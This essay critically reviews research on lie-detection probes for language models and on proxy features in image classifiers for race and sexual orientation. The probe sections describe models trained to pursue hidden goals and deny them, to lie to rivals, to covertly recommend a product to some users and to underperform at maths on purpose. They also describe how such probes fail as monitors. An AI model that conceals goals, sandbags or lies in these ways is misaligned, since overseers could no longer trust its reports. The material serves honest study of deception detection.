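The low rates are also less reassuring than they look. In the published alien example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the alien texts may contain few falsehoods. In the paraphrase example, the model surrounds the lie with remarks about its rewriting, which could dilute the probe's score because the researchers averaged it over the whole response. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other probes or models.

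### The choice of instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in the probes' AUCs each factor explained. The prompts explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

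They conclude that the probes detect the *intent* to deceive, because the prompt affects the intent, while the facts affect only the content. But a probe that detects some feature of the instruction's wording would give the same result. If every pair of prompts produced a probe for lying in general, the choice of pair shouldn't matter so much. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. The team wrote 57 pairs of prompts, seven of them about harmless behaviour such as joking, but compared only three layers.

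On one set of questions where models lie under pressure, the probe with the default prompts had an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A probe whose prompts described dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697, though the researchers chose it because it scored best among many probes on the same data. In one example, the model plays a spokesperson for Boeing and truthfully answers a question about software faults in the 737 MAX, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

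### Personas with false beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes follow the truth or the role. They gave three language models 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, with about 100 yes-or-no questions each. For every question, each model gave a correct answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character, which made 8,916 responses in all. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suits the persona.

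In this dataset, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the ordinary prompt, so a probe can get a perfect score just by recognising the system prompt. To control for this proxy, the researchers built a matched test set in which both true and false answers follow the persona prompt.

They also built three tests in which a suspected proxy points the wrong way:

- **Likelihood:** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a false answer more probable than a true one.
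- **Persona belief:** The prompt says that the persona privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The team evaluated eight earlier probes and a new one of their own. For one of the eight, from Alan Cooney and colleagues' *Did you lie?* (2026), the model is asked that question after its answer, and the probe reads the activations at its yes or no. The wording seems to matter little, since asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful lowered median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79. The table gives AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B, for the new probe and five of the earlier ones.

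| What the probe learned from | Different system prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, without a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
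| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes seemed to work when the system prompts differed, but two of those in the table fell below chance when the prompt was the same. The probe trained on answers that repeated or contradicted the prompt hardly changed, but it did worst on compliance despite having by far the most training data. True answers in that data always agreed with the prompt, so the probe may have learned to detect agreement. Only one of the eight probes scored above chance on compliance, and its scores seem to be inverted, since it got 0.196 on the personas with different prompts.

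The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt requires a wrong answer, so its perfect scores on all three proxy tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, because it wasn't trained on any personas.

That result leaves tone as a possible explanation. When asked whether the moon landing was staged, the ordinary assistant cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist begins "It's obvious". A classifier that sees only the text might separate many such answers, but the main results don't include one for comparison. There are probably other proxies too, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three proxy tests but got 0.171 on personas with the same prompt.

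### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Testers often fit a truth probe on conversations in which the model is supposed to be honest, then apply it to ones in which the model may deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed why the result can be impossible to interpret. It used a simple game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

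| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit is 1 | Truth 1, prescribed answer 1 | Truth 1, prescribed answer 0 |
| Secret bit is 0 | Truth 0, prescribed answer 0 | Truth 0, prescribed answer 1 |

In the "Ally asks" column, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same in every row, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. Training a probe on ally conversations to predict the truth therefore gives the same probe as training it to predict the prescribed answer. Scores on ally conversations, including new ones, can't show whether the probe detects the truth or the prescribed answer.

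With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. When rivals asked, a probe fitted on ally conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low figure for truth does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation got 1.000 for truth from the same activations.

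(The model replied with one of two letters whose meanings changed every time, so the probes couldn't rely on a fixed link between letter and bit.)

The second probe had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Even with perfect aliasing, a probe doesn't have to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models always gave rivals the same answer, whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth with rivals. In another experiment, two probes both scored perfectly with allies, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

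The bit is written in the system prompt, so the successful probe may just detect a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models Jayabahu tested on this version lied reliably. Adding the successful probe's direction to the activations of the model trained to lie made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the results also don't show that the model uses what the probe detects.

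Instruction-pair probes have a related problem, because "the model was told to deceive" and "the model lied" often coincide. If each instruction comes before half of the rival conversations, the two labels agree on a share of them equal to

½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so the labels for instruction and behavior agreed in 78.5% of cases. Gemma 2 9B always obeyed, so its labels agreed in every case and no case could be used to tell them apart. If the labels agree 95% of the time, a tester needs about 500 conversations to get 25 where they differ.

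Jayabahu also ran a control showing that a probe can detect an instruction to lie even when the response is not a lie. The inserted responses in this control made no claim about the bit, so none of them could be a lie and an AUC for lying can't be calculated. The probe still distinguished the honest from the deceptive instruction with an AUC of 0.989 to 1.000. On new conversations with new wordings of the instructions, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.95, though that probe also had less training data.

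### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence so far that probes can detect more than surface cues. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, controlling for length and the number of messages. Half of the transcripts contain a false statement that a reader could identify from the rest of the transcript or common knowledge. They then tested the probes on lies that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript alone.

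The cleanest comparison uses two models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When both deny having the first model's goal, the first is lying and the second is telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. The wording can't easily explain this result, but the two models have different weights, so the probe could be responding to some other effect of their training.

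Comparing denials within a single model avoids that problem. The researchers asked each of eight models about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. But the two kinds of denial answer different questions, and training may have made the model's own goal a more familiar topic.

One of the eight models provides a control for this because it secretly recommends a fictional cloud provider only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. For free users it behaves like the original model, so its denials should be honest and the AUC should fall from 0.997 to about 0.5. It fell to 0.745, so the topic or some other trace of the training probably contributes to the score. However, at a threshold that flags 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to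 enterprise customers and only 2% of those to free users, a difference that is hard to explain by topic.

The probe did no better overall than asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing its probabilities for "No" and "Yes". Both methods had a median AUC of 0.91. These results therefore don't show that the probe detects anything that those probabilities miss.

The AUC of 0.63 is for a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has this goal unless something reminds it. When they put an example of its deliberate underperformance earlier in the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the transcript then contains evidence of the behaviour the model denies, so the text alone could reveal the lie. Explaining missed lies by a lack of belief also makes it harder to refute the claim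 that the probe detects lies, unless there is a separate test of what the model believes.

The researchers tested beliefs separately in another experiment. They kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then told it that the answer key gave a different answer. A model that switched was lying if it then said it would have given the same answer without the key. On the Qwen models from Qwen3.5 9B upwards, the probe and the model's own answer were both nearly perfect. The main results leave out the reasoning, which, in the models the researchers checked, mentioned the key in nearly all deceptive cases but only 60% to 74% of honest ones.

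A model that gives the same answer ten times is usually right, so the answer it switches to when it lies is usually wrong. The probe might therefore be detecting wrong answers rather than lies. Questions that the model consistently gets wrong, paired with a key that gives the right answer, would distinguish between these possibilities, because the model would then be lying when it gave a correct answer.

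The last test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. Except on the smallest model, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.98. But another language model had labelled the answers by reading them, so a reader without the same censorship can detect the lie from the text. The honest answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so the probes may also partly be recognising the question. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question would test this possibility.

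## Proxies that were not on the list: race in X-rays and traits in faces

A tester can control for a possible proxy by matching patients on age, subtracting the scanner's effect or rewriting a prompt, but only after someone has thought of that proxy. Two disputes show how much researchers can learn by excluding the proxies they have named. In both, a network predicts a personal trait surprisingly well, and people disagree about which features it uses.

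### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. Race, which was a possible proxy for disease in earlier sections, is the target here. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection a network was trained on and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from the other two.

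The researchers then tried to predict race without the images:

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | 0.55 |
| Whether the BMI was on record | 0.52 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that the second row is a check for racial differences in whose BMI gets recorded. For mammograms, breast density and age together gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

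Three kinds of model gave nearly the same score for the combined baseline, so the baseline was probably flexible enough. The image networks must therefore use something beyond these variables as recorded, though errors in the records could hide some of a variable's influence.

Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of these and other features may be partly responsible. How many weak proxies would it take? If a proxy has a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the squared distance between the groups' means, in standard deviations, is

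d² = 2 [Φ⁻¹(AUC)]²

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This gives 0.30 for an AUC of 0.65 and 7.07 for 0.97. The squared distances of independent proxies add up, so it would take about 24 independent proxies, each as good as the whole combined baseline, to reach 0.97.

Stratification led to the same conclusion as the baselines. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.95 among X-rays with no finding, and 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of similar BMI. Networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment also did well.

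Changing the images didn't reveal the feature either. Filtering out the coarse structure left pictures that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays, yet networks trained on them still predicted race well. When the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, the AUCs were still about 0.96 and 0.95, though they couldn't check whether some bone was still visible. At 160 × 160 pixels or more, the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the predictions were better than chance.

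*Reading Race* divided each X-ray into nine patches to look for a cue in one place, such as a marker in a corner. With any one patch removed, the AUC for telling White patients from the rest was still 0.90 or 0.91. Training on one patch alone gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for patches in the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. No single marker can explain these results, since the networks can do without any one patch and use most of them alone.

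The researchers conclude in the abstract of the 2022 article that the detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". Their experiments support the narrower claim that the listed proxies explain little of it. In the discussion section, they say they couldn't identify any specific feature that explains the result.

### Two results that people rarely quote

One experiment used a network trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each racial group. The network's AUC for Black patients was 0.75. This result appears in a table but is not discussed in the main text.

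At face value, this result suggests that differences in disease account for nearly half of the usual network's advantage over chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.61 from disease labels or the high AUCs among patients with no finding. Perhaps balancing the diseases left far fewer X-rays to train on. Training another network on a random sample of the same size would test this.

The other result is an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, for predicting race from average pixel values. Brightness could still be the cue, because an average discards most of the information about it. If half the pixels in each X-ray from one group have a grey level of 40 and half have 60, while every pixel in the other group's X-rays has 50, the averages are identical but the grey levels separate the groups perfectly.

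Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, therefore counted how many pixels had each grey level and ignored where the pixels were. They used 298,827 X-rays from three academic centres and MIMIC-CXR, one of the collections in the earlier study. Models given only these counts distinguished Black from White patients with best AUCs of 0.62 to 0.74, depending on the institution.

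Their headline figure is higher, an AUC of 0.77 for telling Black patients from everyone else in the pooled data, but it looks like a mistake. They report an accuracy of 68.5% for the same model, which is worse than the roughly 75% one would get by always answering "not Black". A neural network on the same task had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68. The first model's two figures were probably swapped, which would make its AUC about 0.69.

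So grey levels explain more than the earlier average suggested, but much less than the full image does. They aren't enough to establish a physical cause, because a person's build also affects how many pixels are light or dark. Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear whether image networks use these counts at all.

### Scanner settings, age and sex

Gichoya and colleagues presumed that the hospitals behind two of their collections imaged all patients the same way, whatever their race. Work by William Lotter in 2024 gives a reason to doubt this. He found that technical parameters, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, contribute substantially to race detection, according to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026).

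However, Burns and colleagues also trained networks on full images from a single scanner model, with the voltage and exposure restricted. The AUC was 0.99, the same as without those restrictions. The two findings are compatible because a network can use a technical cue when it is available and do equally well without it. This makes it hard to say how much of the performance such cues explain.

Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, propose age and sex instead. They trained a network on CheXpert to tell White from non-White patients and tested it on sets of MIMIC X-rays with different mixes of men and women. At one extreme, all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women, and at the other extreme this was reversed. The AUC went from about 0.93 to about 0.87. When they varied the mix of patients under and over 40 in the same way, it went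 from about 0.93 to 0.85.

The network's AUC fell by 0.06 when the researchers reversed the link between race and sex. If it had recognised race only by sex, its AUC would have fallen from 1 to 0. So it uses sex, or something related to it, but relies mostly on other information. This is evidence against the researchers' conclusion that predictions of race may come primarily from features such as age and sex.

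### How much race a disease model encodes

The networks so far learned to predict race because researchers trained them to. Hospitals use networks trained to detect disease, so Sutariya and Petersen trained one on MIMIC and fitted a probe for race to its representations. They repeated this with several ways of preparing the X-rays, averaging five training runs for each:

| Preparation | Race, MIMIC | Race, CheXpert | Disease, CheXpert |
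|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Crop to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Mask everything outside the lungs and a margin | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Even out local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

The 0.64 isn't comparable with the 0.94 to 0.99 of the earlier networks, because all the layers of those networks could adapt to recognising race. *Reading Race* reported AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86 on a comparable test. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, varied the images during training and preferred images with more disease labels, which may explain some of the difference.

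They conclude that cropping reduces the encoding of race with little loss in diagnostic performance. But the reduction appears only on CheXpert, which they used only for testing. They trained the probe to predict race from MIMIC images, so its lower score on CheXpert may mean that it transferred less well, not that the representations contain less information about race. Fitting a new probe on part of CheXpert would distinguish these explanations. Cropping also had no consistent effect on fairness. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC.

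Evening out the contrast, as in the last row, changes how many pixels have each grey level, but race was as easy to read as before. This is some evidence that the disease network's information about race doesn't come mainly from those counts, although the adjustment was mild and probably left part of the difference in place.

### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

In 2018, Wang and Kosinski reported that a neural network could judge people's sexual orientation from facial photographs more accurately than human judges. They ran 35,326 photographs from a US dating website through VGG-Face, an existing face-recognition network, and trained a classifier on its output. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person, the classifier picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, it reached 91% and 83%.

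The argument is mainly about the last of the four claims, that the network uses the feature its makers had in mind. Wang and Kosinski emphasised face shape. Gay men in their data seemed to have narrower jaws and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. Wang and Kosinski linked these differences to a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

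Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, pointed to other differences in the averaged faces. For example, the average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, and the average gay man wore glasses. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and used the answers to build a baseline for pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman. If exactly one of the two wears eyeshadow, the baseline picks the other as the lesbian, and otherwise it picks at random. It is right 63% of the time. The accuracy of such a rule is one half plus half the difference between the groups' rates, so the share who wear eyeshadow is 26 percentage points higher among straight women.

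Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about make-up, hair, lipstick, glasses and working outdoors, raised the accuracy to 70%. A trait can differ markedly between groups and still be a poor proxy. For example, women over six feet tall were four times as common among lesbians (2% compared with 0.5%), but guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

The 70% is close to the network's 71%, but the comparison is weak because the survey didn't include the people in the photographs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give no baseline for men, for whom the network did best. Even if the scores were equal on the same people, the network might be using something else.

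Their best candidate is camera angle. A photograph from slightly below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, which mimics the feature Wang and Kosinski emphasised. The critics suggest that straight men tend to take selfies from below and straight women from above, while gay men and lesbians take them from the front. They infer this from details of the averaged faces, such as how visible the nostrils are, and didn't measure the angles of individual photographs.

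VGG-Face's output contains some information about head direction and facial expression, though a network designed to recognise the same person from any angle should ignore both. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a classifier on that output to detect heads turned to the right, and it got all 576 test images correct. Another classifier distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time.

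The survey also helped with a dispute about beards. Wang and Kosinski suggested that gay men's fainter beards might reflect hormones before birth. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than gay men of that age to have a beard, moustache or goatee, but among men in their forties the difference disappeared. Fashion explains this pattern more easily than hormones do. (The survey grouped people by attraction here, not by the label they use for themselves.)

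### The reply and a replication

In *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang reply that the classifier did about as well on Facebook photographs, so the dating photographs weren't unusually revealing. People also judged sexual orientation no better from the dating photographs than others had from standardised laboratory photographs.

Neither point rules out self-presentation. People choose their Facebook photographs too, so the new test set still contains the proxy, much as patients treated for pneumothorax have chest drains at any hospital. In an earlier study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from one set of online photographs, but with only 52% accuracy from Facebook photographs that the men's friends had posted. Human judges can also miss a cue that a network detects, as happened with the X-rays. Kosinski and Wang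 themselves list make-up, necklines, baseball caps and smiling among the differences they found.

Their strongest point, about privacy, is that software able to predict people's sexual orientation from ordinary photographs puts those people at risk whether it uses the jaw or eyeshadow. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that there are privacy concerns but see mass surveillance as the larger problem. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that such studies, in pursuing scientific precision, strip the context from something inherently social.

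In 2019, John Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. A deep network predicted sexual orientation correctly 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. Leuner also tested several of the critics' suggestions, and found that changing a person's make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle didn't change the predictions. Head angle had no correlation with sexual orientation in these photographs. This is the best evidence against the critics' explanations, although several cues could still matter together even if none matters alone.

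But Leuner also trained a model on heavily blurred photographs, and it reached 63% for men and 72% for women. That is 13 points above chance for men and 22 for women, compared with 18 and 27 for the network. The blur removes most details of the face and leaves mainly colours and brightness, so the model may have used lighting, skin tone, hair colour or background. Coarse features such as the width of the face may also survive. Leuner's study confirms that the photographs predict sexual orientation, and Kosinski and Wang count it as a successful replication, but Leuner left open how much of the prediction comes from the shape of the face.

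### Controlling the photographs

Researchers can better exclude self-presentation by taking the photographs themselves, as Kosinski and two colleagues did in a 2024 study of political orientation. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory, all facing the camera with a neutral expression. The participants wore the same black T-shirt, removed jewellery and make-up, pulled back their hair and, if necessary, shaved.

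The researchers subtracted what age, gender and ethnicity predicted from each person's score on a political questionnaire, then tried to predict the remainder from the face. The correlation was 0.22 for the algorithm and 0.21 for human judges. When the algorithm could also use age, gender and ethnicity, its correlation rose to 0.31. A model built on the laboratory photographs also predicted the political orientation of 3,401 politicians from ordinary pictures, with a correlation of about 0.13.

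This is much better evidence of a signal in the face itself than anything in the earlier dispute, because the procedure removes whole groups of proxies, including ones nobody had named. But the signal is small, since a correlation of 0.22 means the predictions explain about 5% of the variance. If both variables are normally distributed, that correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60 for telling the more conservative half of the participants from the more liberal half.

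Kosinski's 2021 study used ordinary photographs of more than a million people and reported 69% accuracy for pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Self-presentation probably explains some of the difference between this result and the laboratory study's, but the algorithm also had far fewer faces to learn from in the laboratory study.

The 2024 study also reports that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. Body weight changes the lower face, so critics could, for example, test whether the correlation holds among people of similar weight. These findings don't apply to sexual orientation, which would need a separate study with controlled photographs.

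### Looking for what is left

When a model performs better than its listed proxies can explain, the tester can look for new proxies that account for the rest. It would be premature to call the unexplained part "the signal", just as the variance that ICON leaves unexplained has no identified source. A useful method is to compare patients who have the same diagnosis but different scores, because the diagnosis can't explain the difference.

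In the hospital example, the lesion detector finds 30 of the 60 diseased patients on the fixed scanner and misses the other 30. The tester compares the two groups on every recorded field, including those nobody thought relevant, such as the time of day, the room and the technician. If 27 of the 30 detected patients came in at night but only 3 of the 30 missed patients did, the tester adds time of day to the list of proxies.

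It may be harmless. Patients who come in at night may have larger lesions, which are easier to detect. And if many of the 640 healthy patients also came in at night, the time can't be the whole explanation, since the detector raised no false alarms. The tester can compare detected and missed patients with lesions of similar size, or test the model on new patients whose lesions are equally large by day and by night. With hundreds of fields, some will differ by chance, so the tester also needs to confirm any discovery on patients not used in the search.

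People trying to prove Wang and Kosinski wrong thought of camera angle, which wasn't in the records. It therefore helps to ask sceptics for possible proxies before publication and to let them examine the images and scores. Wang and Kosinski published their data and code, but they anonymised the data first, and critics can't measure camera angles without the faces. In such cases, the researchers could agree to run the critics' tests themselves.

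A critic who suggests a proxy should also say how to measure it and what result would count against it. Leuner could check the suggestion that straight men photograph themselves from below, whereas an unspecified hidden confounder is always possible and can't be refuted. For race in X-rays, a single proxy offered as the full explanation would have to predict race with an AUC of about 0.97 by itself, which excludes everything on the original list.

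Ideally, the researchers name the remaining feature and measure it without the network. If they believe that a fracture model uses the width of the fracture line, radiologists can measure that width on each X-ray. The width alone should predict the target about as well as the network does. Among fractures with equally wide lines, the network's scores should hardly vary. Widening the line in an image, with nothing else changed, should raise the score.

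Nobody has yet found a feature that passes such tests for race in chest X-rays. Grey levels fail the first test because, even with a single scanner model at a fixed voltage, their AUC was only about 0.75, compared with 0.99 for full images.
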